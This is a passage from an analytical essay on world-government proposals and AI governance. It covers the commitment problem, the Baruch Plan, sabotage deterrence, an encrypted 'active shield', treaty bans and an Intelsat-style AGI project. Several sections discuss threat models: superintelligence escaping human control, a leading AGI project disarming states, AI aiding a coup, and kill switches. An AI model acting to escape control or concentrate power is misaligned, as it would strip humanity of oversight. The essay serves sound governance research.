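The political scientist Scott Sagan found a similar problem at nuclear sites. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards to protect them. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards could make the sites less safe, for three reasons:

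- common-mode error: a backup can share the fault it is meant to cover, or introduce a new one, as when an additional guard is secretly working for the thieves;
- social shirking: each guard does less because the others are there;
- overcompensation: people who feel safer take more risks.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as it gained more guards and reported that the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. The simulation is only indirect evidence about states, but the mechanisms carry over fairly well. A post on Arms Control Wonk (2009) applied Sagan's argument to reports that Pakistan might set up a second nuclear arsenal away from its normal depots. A second arsenal might survive if somebody seized the first, but it would also give thieves another target.

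States can shirk by leaving a common danger to others. They can also overcompensate, for example by taking more risks with a dangerous technology because they expect somebody else to have a cure. Common-mode error may be the most serious problem, because the world probably has fewer independent backups than it has governments. Hanson observes that officials and experts from different countries increasingly belong to one community, and that governments are reluctant to depart far from its consensus on matters such as medicine, finance and nuclear power. If nearly 200 governments follow the same mistaken advice, or run their laboratories and armies with the same faulty AI system, they can fail together even without a world authority.

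## The danger of getting from many powers to one

A world authority could be safer than today's states and still be a bad idea if creating it started a war. Suppose that the present order has a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe in the next century, and that an established world authority would have only an 8 per cent chance. Creating the authority lowers the total risk only if the attempt has less than about a 13 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, because 0.87 × 0.92 is about 0.80, the present order's chance of avoiding one. The Foresight Institute's last objection to world government is that the attempt carries this risk, because frightened states may attack before it is complete.

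### Why a state might fight instead of submitting

War destroys things both sides value, so rivals should usually be able to find a deal both prefer to fighting. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explains why they sometimes can't. One reason is the commitment problem: a side that is about to become stronger cannot bind itself to keep today's deal once it has the power to break it.

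Suppose two powers are in dispute over something worth 1 in total. Each has an even chance of winning a war but would lose 0.2 in the fighting either way, so each can expect 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from war. Both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 0.3. Now suppose one of them is about to create a world authority that nobody could resist, and promises the other a permanent share of 0.4. Even if the promise is sincere, once the authority existed it could cut that share to nothing, and the other power would have to accept.

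The weaker state will therefore fight now if it expects less than 0.3 after consolidation. If a broken promise would leave it with nothing, it should accept the offer only if it thinks the authority is at least 75 per cent likely to keep its word.

As Fearon points out, a state whose rival is growing stronger fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. It doesn't have to expect an attack, or be unsure of its rival's motives as in the security dilemma, because even a fairly decent government tends to ask for more when nobody can refuse.

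Fearon's examples are suggestive but not conclusive. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia could have promised not to press its advantage in the Balkans later, but nobody could have enforced the promise. This made Germany more willing to risk war, though Fearon doubts that it caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. This led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid.

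Surprise attacks make agreement harder still. If whoever attacks first wins 65 per cent of the time, each side can expect 0.45 from attacking, so only a nearly equal split will keep the peace. If the first attacker wins 80 per cent of the time, each side can expect 0.6, and no split gives both of them that much. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in surprise attacks, wars against a rising rival and disputes over territory that brings further power.

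### Guarantees that might prevent the war

The founders of a world authority could compensate the reluctant state in advance, but only if there is enough time before consolidation. If that period accounts for 10% of everything at stake, then even giving the state all of it falls well short of the 30% the state could win by fighting. Slow change is much safer. If waiting a year lowers what the state could win by fighting from 30% to 28%, a modest concession this year can make up for the loss, and the two sides can bargain again next year.

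They could also let the state keep some means of resisting. Fearon notes that a rising power may gain by giving away some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let their rivals take compensating territory. If the state still had a 30 per cent chance of winning a war after consolidation, it could expect 0.1 from fighting and would need only 67 per cent confidence in the promise, instead of 75. To be sure of 0.3 without trusting anybody, it would have to keep its even chance of winning. That is the most reliable guarantee, but it would stop the new authority from becoming a singleton.

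A written constitution requires less sacrifice from the founders but more trust from everybody else. In March 1861 the American Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently protected slavery in the states that had it, and President Lincoln said he did not object. Seven slave states had already left the Union, and none came back. Their cause was evil, but they distrusted a written guarantee, as the commitment problem predicts a minority will when it expects the majority to keep growing.

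Finally, the founders could increase the damage the state would suffer by resisting. If war would do the state more than 0.5 in damage, it has nothing to gain from fighting and may submit even if it expects nothing afterwards. Nuclear weapons can easily do that much damage, but they do it to both sides. A state that has them, or may soon have them, can refuse to join and dare the founders to attack.

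### The Baruch Plan

The Soviet Union did not yet have nuclear weapons when it refused to join a nuclear authority in 1946, but it was working hard to get them. The fullest proposal for such an authority was the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which consultants led by Robert Oppenheimer drafted for the American State Department that March. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the consultants assumed that inspections would not be enough. They proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own all the world's fissionable raw materials and alone carry out any work with military uses. States could still run power stations, using material that the consultants wrongly believed could be made useless for bombs.

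The report also addressed the commitment problem by proposing that the authority spread its reactors and factories among many countries, so that no state would be far ahead of the others if the arrangement broke down. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the report relied on openness and cooperation to enforce the rules, not on immediate punishment. But the United States would hand over its bombs only in the last stage, and the report did not specify when the country would stop making new ones.

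President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", in words that Williams (2005) quotes. By then he had changed the plan in several ways:

- No member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a state that broke the rules.
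- Punishment would be swift and certain, and might include an atomic attack.
- The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States revealed anything comparable.
- Private companies would do much of the mining and refining.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made the opposite proposal. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, the veto would remain, and each country would punish its own offenders. Each plan required the other side to give up its main advantage first. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the American plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards, its uranium supplies and its scientific progress, before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

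The Soviet Union had other reasons to refuse. Inspectors might find the sites that American bombers would need to hit, and foreign visitors might weaken the regime's control over its people. America and its allies dominated the United Nations, so a Soviet physicist who advised the delegation predicted that the authority would probably be American in practice. Stalin was also determined to have his own bomb. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

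Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each probably have been enough. Baruch's obsession with removing the veto was a mistake, since a veto could not have stopped other states from going to war against a state that cheated. But better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a mortal threat. Many American officials also wanted to keep the bomb and expected their monopoly to last for years. Zaidi and Dafoe think that success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military strength or a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior role.

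This is a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing too much from its outcome. They also find it remarkable that a state with a monopoly on such a weapon seriously discussed giving it up. The Soviet reaction adds a third option to Fearon's choice between fighting and submitting, which is to refuse and build one's own weapon. That avoided a war in 1946, but it began the arms race that the plan was meant to prevent.

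### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the United States should use its atomic monopoly before it ended. In October 1945 he proposed a confederation under American leadership that would control the most powerful weapons. He wrote that if the Soviet Union still refused to join after time for reflection, a war against it would be justified, and a pretext "would not be difficult to find". According to The Spectator (1947), he later praised the Acheson-Lilienthal report but insisted that only a world government with a monopoly of the main weapons could stop states from making atomic bombs during a war.

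People have argued ever since about whether this was a call for preventive war. Nigel Lawson, later Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, heard Russell speak at Westminster School in 1948 and remembered him recommending a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb. Nicholas Griffin, who edited Russell's letters, replied that Russell was discussing what would follow if Soviet aggression continued, a condition Lawson had forgotten. David Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, agrees with Griffin and argues that Russell wanted to threaten war to avoid one, much as a police officer might mention the death penalty to get a confession.

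Ray Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994), accepts that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war, but only a conditional one. His *Response to Lackey on "Conditional Preventive War"* adds that Russell believed the Soviets would probably give in. Douglas Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"* (1996), thinks this excuses very little, since a man who has resolved to murder the next girl he meets in a pink polka-dot dress is no better for thinking that he probably won't meet one. Lackey argues that the threat would have needed a public and irrevocable commitment to carry it out in order to be effective, so it would have been either a useless bluff or a commitment to mass killing.

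Blitz and Perkins give a fairer account of what Russell meant, but Lackey's argument is more relevant to anyone thinking of copying Russell. Russell's reasoning has some force. Suppose a war in 1947 would have killed 10 million people and a later one 500 million. An ultimatum with a 50 per cent chance of starting the first war would have been worth making if it prevented a later war that had more than a 1 per cent chance of happening. But this assumes that the United States could have won quickly and set up a lasting authority. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, it had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where many of its targets were, and the Soviet army would probably have overrun much of Europe.

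Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but he would have founded it without the Soviet Union if necessary and let it join later. This plan was much less dangerous than an ultimatum. Blitz objects that it would have left the main obstacle in place, but he also criticises Russell for ignoring the American diplomat George Kennan, who warned that open threats would make it harder for Moscow to give way without losing face. By the mid-1950s, when both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, Russell had changed his approach and turned to neutral countries as mediators.

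### If the first AGI project becomes a government

Advanced AI might let one project gain the power that Russell wanted for his confederation without first defeating anyone. Forethought, in its work-in-progress note of January 2026, thinks the first AGI project could become a de facto world government this way. The project's board would decide what its AI systems should aim for and how to interpret unclear instructions. If those systems quickly produced superintelligence, the board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and sabotage competing projects. The board could choose to share this power, but nobody could force it to.

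This can happen only if progress is fast, goes far and stays concentrated in a project that needs little help from outsiders. If any of these three conditions fails, the first project may be only the first of several. Forethought does not know how likely it is that all three will hold, but thinks nobody can rule it out.

These conditions also make the commitment problem hardest to solve. Fast progress leaves little time to pay other states in advance. A large lead makes their later resistance hopeless, and a concentrated project doesn't need their goodwill. Forethought therefore warns that excluded states may steal the project's AI models, neglect safety to catch up, or attack its facilities. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's theory to AI, also argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state completes a superintelligence.

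Forethought wants the project to share major benefits with excluded countries and give them credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty. The benefits are easier to provide because the project can deliver them early. The assurances would be more credible if other states received copies of the most capable models, since those states would then have some power themselves. But the copies would make theft and misuse more likely, and Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power over the project.

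Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang took a different approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks heads the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for dominance through AI, and call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state might begin with spying and covert interference, go on to cyberattacks on power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. The expectation of sabotage should deter states from making the bid. This deterrence would prevent a single project from taking over the world, and might give rivals a reason to negotiate.

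Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states would struggle to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, detect it in time and stop it reliably. Jason Ross Arnold also argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that detection would be difficult, because a software breakthrough may be invisible from outside and a harmless project may look threatening.

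Sabotage is also a much milder punishment than nuclear war, so it has to work much more often to be a deterrent. Suppose a government would gain 0.5 from dominance and lose 0.1 in equipment and time from sabotage. To deter it, its rivals would need at least an 83 per cent chance of detecting and stopping its project. If the punishment were a nuclear war in which it would lose 5, a chance of about 9 per cent would be enough. A government that doubted its ability to stop a rival's project later would have reason to attack sooner, perhaps before the project had done anything wrong. Hendrycks and his co-authors can fairly reply that states will have the means and the motive to sabotage each other whether or not anybody recommends it.

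### A slower route

The world could also unite without a war or a breakthrough. Karim Jebari and Julia Adler argue in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (2025), a paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, that states are likely to unite eventually and that this would make human extinction less likely. They define a world system of governance as institutions that settle disputes, make wars between states much rarer and help states cooperate. It could be a world state or a close union of independent countries.

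They draw on three schools of thought about international relations:

- Some realists have argued since 1945 that states can no longer protect their people from nuclear weapons, and so have good reason to accept a common power.
- The constructivist Alexander Wendt argues that people and states want others to recognise them as equals, and that only a world state can secure this for everyone. He guesses that it will take about 200 years.
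- Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to reinforce one another until war becomes practically impossible, as it has between members of the European Union.

Jebari and Adler argue that such a system would reduce the risk from war, arms races and failures to cooperate in a pandemic. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the gain would be small, because the American government already has reason to protect about 4 per cent of humanity and a world government would care about survival only some 20 times as much. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit would come from ending the rivalry rather than from caring more. This is a good answer, because great powers have often taken risks out of fear of each other that they would not have taken alone.

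Jebari and Adler's prediction is weaker than their account of the benefits. The three schools disagree about what to expect. The realist John Mearsheimer thinks that oceans make it too hard for any state to dominate the globe and that states will not surrender their independence to institutions. Jebari and Adler answer that satellites, drones and cyberattacks have made distance less important. They also point out that trade rose from about 25 per cent of world output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022, but most of that growth came before the financial crisis of 2008. They consider only extinction, so they leave out the risk of a lasting tyranny.

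A slow union largely avoids the commitment problem, since no single step leaves a member helpless. France and West Germany put their coal and steel under a common authority in 1952, and each could see that the other was giving up the same thing. The drawback is that a disaster could happen before the union is complete. Jebari and Adler cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that human extinction or an irreversible collapse has a one in six chance of happening this century. At that rate, the chance of such a disaster during Wendt's 200 years would be about 31 per cent. If AGI arrives within a few decades, states will also have to deal with it long before trade and institutions have united them.

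### Cooperation on AI by autumn 2026

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two leading AI powers had agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China's statement called the latter the China-US AI dialogue. As of early October, the next exchange was due by November.

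Four days after that announcement, Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

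Both agreements centralise less power than a treaty with inspections would. Neither government gave up control over any decision, and the accord does not bind Chinese companies. Nobody has reason to start a war over arrangements this weak, and the incident channel could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But neither agreement would let the United States or China check whether the other was about to build a system that could dominate it.

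## Arrangements that centralise some powers and divide the rest

The United States and China would have to accept some authority above them both to be sure that neither was building a system that could dominate the other. That authority could have fewer powers than a full world government. Several writers propose giving a central body only the powers that separate states can't safely hold, and dividing the rest so that nobody can take control of everything.

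### Security from neighbours and from rulers

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people are unsafe both under anarchy, where nobody can stop their neighbours from attacking them, and under hierarchy, where nobody can stop their ruler. John Locke thought the ruler was the greater danger, writing in the seventeenth century that a person at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others is much worse off than a person at the mercy of 100,000 separate men. Deudney's remedy is "negarchy", an order based on mutual restraint, in which each part ideally has enough power to stop the others from using violence but not enough to rule them.

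Restraints on violence can come from nature or from institutions, as Takashi Inoguchi (2008) explains in a review of *Bounding Power*, Deudney's main book on the subject. A mountain range protects people on both sides until someone invents a weapon that can cross it, and then they need institutions to protect them instead. Nuclear missiles can reach any country, so Deudney concludes in the book that security now requires a world government whose parts restrain each other. He agrees with supporters of world government that anarchy has become too dangerous, and with their opponents that an unchecked ruler would be no safer.

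Daniel Deudney's historical example, in *The Philadelphian system* (1995), is the American Union between 1787 and 1861. It had a president, a congress and courts, but no monopoly of legitimate force, because the states kept their own militias. This made it hard for a president to become a tyrant. James Madison calculated in 1788 that the federal government could support an army of at most 30,000 men, who would face nearly half a million militiamen. When farmers in Pennsylvania rebelled against a tax on whiskey in 1794, President Washington had to call up the militias of four states to suppress them. The arrangement also made it hard for a president to fight a war. In the War of 1812 the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused to supply their militias.

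The Union also gave minorities many ways to block a decision. For example, each state had two senators, whatever its population. John Calhoun, a senator who defended slavery, called the power to prevent action the "negative power" and argued that it was what made a constitution.

This balance broke down as the country grew. In 1849 there were 15 free states and 15 slave states, so neither side could outvote the other in the Senate. California joined as a free state in 1850, and in 1860 Abraham Lincoln won the presidency without carrying any slave state. Southern leaders concluded that they were losing their veto for good. The two sides also disagreed about whether final authority lay with the people of each state or with a national majority, and so about whether a state could leave. Both had militias and trained officers, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people. The historian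 James McPherson notes that "the United States" was usually a plural noun before the war and became singular afterwards.

The Union kept the peace between its members for over 70 years, but it protected only people who had a share of power. About four million people were enslaved in 1860, and slaveholders had used the Union's vetoes to preserve slavery. A world union that let every government block interference could protect a murderous government in the same way.

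Inoguchi's main objection is that Deudney does not explain how the world could form such a union without the violence and hierarchy it is meant to prevent. For example, someone would have to persuade the nuclear states to give up their weapons. The American founders had an easier task, since their states had just fought a war as allies and none could quickly destroy the others.

### A shield that nobody owns

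The Foresight Institute would apply mutual restraint to machines. It proposes a multipolar active shield, a network of sensors and robots that would stop attacks with engineered pathogens, drones or nanotechnology (machines built with atomic precision). The shield would work in four steps:

1. Sensors record how people use dangerous technology, and encrypt the records.
2. Software searches the encrypted records for signs of an attack that all the parties agreed on beforehand.
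3. If it finds one, it reveals that record and keeps the rest secret.
4. Machines belonging to several independent parties stop the attack. The parties also watch each other, and if one misuses its machines, the others combine against it.

A bomb-sniffing dog reacts if a bag contains explosives, and its handler learns nothing else about the contents. Software could do the same with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer analyse data without being able to read it. A zero-knowledge proof could then show that the search had followed the agreed rules, without revealing what it had searched. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, oversaw an early attempt at privacy-preserving surveillance called ThinThread, which would have encrypted data about individuals until a judge found probable cause to suspect them of a serious crime. The agency cancelled it and later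 adopted a system without those protections.

The sensors would have to be very intrusive. Few people have private reasons to handle uranium, so inspectors can look for it without learning much about anybody's life. But someone could make a pathogen in a small laboratory with ordinary equipment, and the Foresight Institute accepts that even homes might not stay private. It says people should be appalled by surveillance on this scale and resist it. It offers the shield in case resistance fails, because it would prefer surveillance with built-in limits to surveillance without them.

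Suppose five parties each run an equal part of the shield, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of going rogue. If three are enough to overpower the other two, the chance that a rogue majority takes over is about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single operator. But if one party has more than half of the force, the others can't restrain it, and the chance of a takeover is 10 per cent again. The parties would also run the same published software, so a flaw in it could let an attacker take over all five parts at once.

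The Foresight Institute admits that it has not solved three problems. One, which programmers call the oracle problem, is that the software depends on its sensors. Cryptography can prove that a computer processed a reading correctly, but not that the reading was true, so a laboratory that fooled its sensors would look innocent.

Leaks are even harder to deal with, because the other parties can see an attack by one party's robots but may not notice if that party secretly reads private records. The system hides most of what it observes, so outsiders can't easily check that nobody has access to the hidden material. A government could quietly collect material for blackmail while the shield appeared to work perfectly.

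The last problem is deploying the shield. Because the network can disarm a rival as well as an attacker, deploying it could provoke the same kind of first strike as founding a world government. The parties could avoid this by deploying their parts of the network together, but the United States and China would first have to give up much of their military power. The Foresight Institute says it has no simple answer and greatly fears that the shield would itself be a permanent military takeover.

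It also suggests a much smaller first step, in which every armed drone would carry a recorder, like a police officer's body camera, and the public would see the footage after 20 years. Campaigners could later push for a shorter delay. The recorders would make crimes harder to hide, though they wouldn't stop an attack, and no state would have reason to fear them enough to start a war.

### Technologies that favour defence

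Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack. He calls this "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration. Unlike some defences, a good vaccine works without anyone having to decide what counts as an attack. One of Buterin's examples is Switzerland, whose mountains helped its people stay independent and govern themselves locally. He hopes that vaccines, air filters, secure software and better ways of checking information could do the same for everyone.

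Unlike policing, some defences can work without being nearly perfect. Suppose each person with an engineered virus infects three others. If filters, masks and vaccines together prevent 70 per cent of those infections, each person infects 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out. If each person would otherwise infect ten others, the defences would have to prevent more than 90 per cent of infections. That is much harder, but still far easier than stopping all but one plot in 95,000. The defences also work against natural diseases, so a country can benefit from them even if nobody attacks it.

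No comparable defence against a hostile superintelligence exists, and perhaps none is possible. Buterin acknowledged this gap in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), where he considered a temporary pause in case milder measures failed. Under this scheme, large AI computers would stop working unless three international bodies all renewed permission every week. The permission would apply to every machine or none, so the bodies could halt everyone for a year or two but could not secretly exempt a favoured government.

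This arrangement is a clever way to centralise a power while making it less useful to a tyrant. However, anyone who controlled one of the three bodies could still extort others by threatening to shut down the world's AI. In each of nine informal polls that Buterin ran on Twitter, most respondents preferred waiting ten more years for advanced AI to letting one group monopolise it, though his followers are unlikely to be representative of people in general.

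### A ban by treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a much longer halt, under a treaty that stops all countries from developing superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods will escape human control and kill everyone. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that states should be willing to bomb a data centre that breaks the ban.

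Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of tyranny in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an online supplement to their book. They argue that governments already ban some dangerous technologies, such as chemical weapons, without becoming totalitarian, and that one more ban would matter to the AI industry but add very little to the power of the state. The treaty would also forbid governments to build superintelligence themselves. They also think the ban could leave ordinary people alone, because the most advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.

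A ban on superintelligence is less dangerous than a monopoly on it if someone captures the institution in charge. Someone who captured the inspectorate would gain information and the power to obstruct, but no superintelligence. Inspections also need not intrude on most people's privacy, at least for now. AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022, so inspectors could ignore nearly all the world's computers.

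That could change as researchers find ways to get the same results with less computing power. If a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and that number falls by two-thirds each year, it would need about five after nine years, which is below the limit that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. They agree that people might eventually be able to do such work on a laptop, and conclude that the ban should start soon and cover research as well as chips. But policing research is much more intrusive than counting data centres, because inspectors have to judge what people may study and publish.

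Control over chips brings other dangers. Spies who obtained the authority's records would learn where the most valuable computers were and what their owners used them for. If the authority could switch off chips remotely, so could anyone who stole its codes. Requiring several parties to approve each large training run would prevent any of them from starting one alone, but it would also give each party a veto that outsiders could try to control through bribery or extortion. Limiting the rules to very large data centres and reviewing them every year would reduce these risks, but the size threshold would have to change as the technology improved.

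The chemical weapons ban is only a partly reassuring precedent. The countries that joined it had destroyed all their declared stocks by 2023, but Syria used sarin on its own people in 2017, four years after joining. A ban that prevents most chemical attacks is still worth having, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, one successful violation would be enough to kill everyone. Their treaty would therefore have to work much better than the one they cite. Threatening to bomb data centres might deter a small country, but bombing those of a nuclear power could start a nuclear war.

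### Intelsat for AGI

Other writers expect somebody to build AGI regardless, and would prefer that several governments share control of it. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models it on Intelsat, an organisation of mostly Western countries that built the first global network of communications satellites.

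The United States could have built the Intelsat satellite network alone. It chose to share the project, mainly to win support in its rivalry with the Soviet Union, but kept most of the control. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, under rules that guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent. On 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of other members with 12.5 per cent of the votes, which meant winning over some of the Europeans. If the members could not agree on matters such as the budget or launches within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans alone could delay such a decision but not prevent it. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

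The founders agreed on these rules in only two years, partly because there were few founders and partly because they called the agreement temporary and required themselves to negotiate a permanent one later. The satellites covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 per cent.

MacAskill's version would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would ban large training runs outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI. Non-members that respected the ban would get a share of the profits and access to some of the models.

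Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a project in which the United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and could decide most things alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. These include which company to hire, when to deploy or release a model, and what limits to put on the model's aims, such as a rule that it must not be loyal to one country or person. The series argues that giving other countries a say in only a few decisions should secure most of the benefit without too much bureaucracy.

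The United States might be able to meet the requirement for two-thirds of the votes by itself. It would have 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders would have 15 per cent, so together they would have 67 per cent, just enough to pass a major decision. But companies could buy up to 23 per cent in shares that carry no votes. If they bought all of it and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. The protection against it acting alone is therefore the requirement that founding members agree. The United States would need the support of five of its eight partners, so any four of them could block a major decision.

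In addition to votes, MacAskill proposes physical and technical safeguards to stop an American government from seizing the project once it had AGI. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and all of them would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them so that unlocking them required two-thirds of the founders. These measures might not be enough, because American troops could reach the data centres on American soil and try to disable the switches before anyone used them. If one leader could use a switch alone, an extortionist would also need to intimidate only one of the nine leaders.

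The time limit may be the hardest part of Intelsat to copy. MacAskill's treaty would expire five years after the project developed AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner, and the members would then negotiate a permanent agreement. In the 1960s all sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States gained by accepting a good temporary deal and a worse permanent one. With AGI the lead might grow, and the other members could have to negotiate with a country that no longer needed them. Forethought says the United States might then be less willing to accept such a deal, and leaves open whether anyone could enforce the agreement against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

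The United States did not depend on its allies' technology to build satellites, but it can't currently make the most advanced AI chips without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. This gives other countries real bargaining power before the project starts, though they would lose much of it once the project had enough chips.

As with a single Western project, MacAskill hopes for a lead long enough to allow a slowdown at dangerous moments, but fear of China could make that lead just as hard to use. The project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He would accept getting AGI sooner in return for more control over it.

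He tentatively thinks an international project is the best feasible option, but worries that it would be slow and badly run, and would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. He admits that the choice of the nine founding countries, which contain less than a tenth of the world's people, is unjust to most of humanity. He also expects many details of his proposal to be wrong, and Forethought does not currently plan to continue the research.

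His view is compatible with that of his colleagues Hadshar and Davidson, who tentatively oppose merging the West's AGI projects into one. They compared a single project with several competing ones, but the case for his plan is much stronger if the alternative is a project that belongs to the American government alone.

### Checks inside a project

Even with votes between countries, a project's own managers could ignore a warning. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) designs internal checks for a project run by the American government, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Most of the checks make it easier to stop than to continue.

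Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run they thought was dangerous. A more senior person would have to approve a longer pause, and the board would have the final decision. Toyota similarly lets anyone on the production line pull a cord to stop it. False alarms need not take much time. If each of 500 employees raised one every ten years and each alarm took an hour to resolve, the project would lose about 50 hours a year.

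Continuing would be harder. Before training a large model, using it inside the project or giving it access to new systems, the staff would have to present evidence that the step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. The board members would be civilian experts on AI risk. Congress would make their decisions binding, whereas the board that oversees America's nuclear weapons plants can only make recommendations. One group of auditors would check whether managers followed the rules, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage.

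Employees could also challenge a decision anonymously, through a representative who would argue for them before a panel, ideally of people outside their chain of command. America's nuclear regulator has a comparable process, but fear of retaliation has often discouraged officials from using such channels. Using a representative is a sensible way to address that fear, though in a small team managers may easily guess who complained.

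These checks would help most against accidents and wishful thinking. They would do less against a president who wanted to misuse the project, because the board would judge only whether a system was technically safe, not what the government did with it. A perfectly reliable AI system could still help carry out a coup. Hastings-Woodhouse says concentration of power deserves serious attention but is outside the scope of the proposal. An international project could use the same checks and would also include governments with their own reasons to object.

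### How the designs compare

In the table, "good" means that a design deals well with a danger, "fair" that it deals with part of it, and "poor" that it does little or makes the danger worse. An asterisk marks a rating supported only by argument. The other ratings have some historical support, though often from a single case or a different technology. Defensive technology gets the best ratings partly because it doesn't require anyone to give up power, but some weapons may have no defence. The designs can be combined. For example, a country could develop vaccines while it negotiated a ban on superintelligence.

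| Danger | Union of mutual restraint | Active shield | Defensive technology | Treaty ban on superintelligence | Joint AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by small groups | Fair*: it could police every region, but vetoes might delay action | Good*: it could stop attacks anywhere if its sensors were reliable | Fair: vaccines limit epidemics, but some weapons may have no antidote | Fair*: nobody could misuse superintelligence, but pathogens and existing AI would remain | Fair*: it would guard the best models, but not those already public |
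| Races between rivals | Fair: the American states avoided war with each other for over 70 years, then fought | Fair*: rivals would have less to fear once it was running | Fair: missile submarines made striking first less attractive, but the arms race went on | Fair: treaties have limited some weapons, but the Soviet Union cheated on biological ones | Fair*: members would stop racing each other, but perhaps not China |
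| Capture | Fair: no president seized total power, but slaveholders used their vetoes to protect slavery | Fair*: the parties could resist one rogue, but not a rogue majority or a secret leak | Good*: there is no central office to seize | Good*: a captor would gain inspectors, not a superintelligence | Poor*: one country would have most of the votes and half the data centres |
| Coercion of members | Fair*: a coercer would need many people to force action, but few to block it | Fair*: nobody can frighten a sensor, but they can threaten the people who set its rules | Good*: few officials would have powers worth extorting | Fair: great powers could press weaker members, as they do in the Security Council | Fair*: four partners could block a major decision, but the United States could threaten each of them |
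| Irreversible failure | Fair: the states survived the Union's collapse, but only after a terrible war | Poor*: a takeover of the shield could be permanent | Good*: countries could try different defences and replace those that failed | Good*: governments could lift a mistaken ban later | Poor*: a member with superintelligence could refuse to renegotiate |
| Transition | Poor: the Baruch Plan failed, and Deudney offers no clear route | Poor*: whoever deployed it first could disarm the others | Good: countries already develop vaccines without alarming their neighbours | Fair*: nobody would gain dominance, but enforcing the ban could start a war | Fair: the founders of Intelsat agreed in two years, but satellites threatened nobody's survival |
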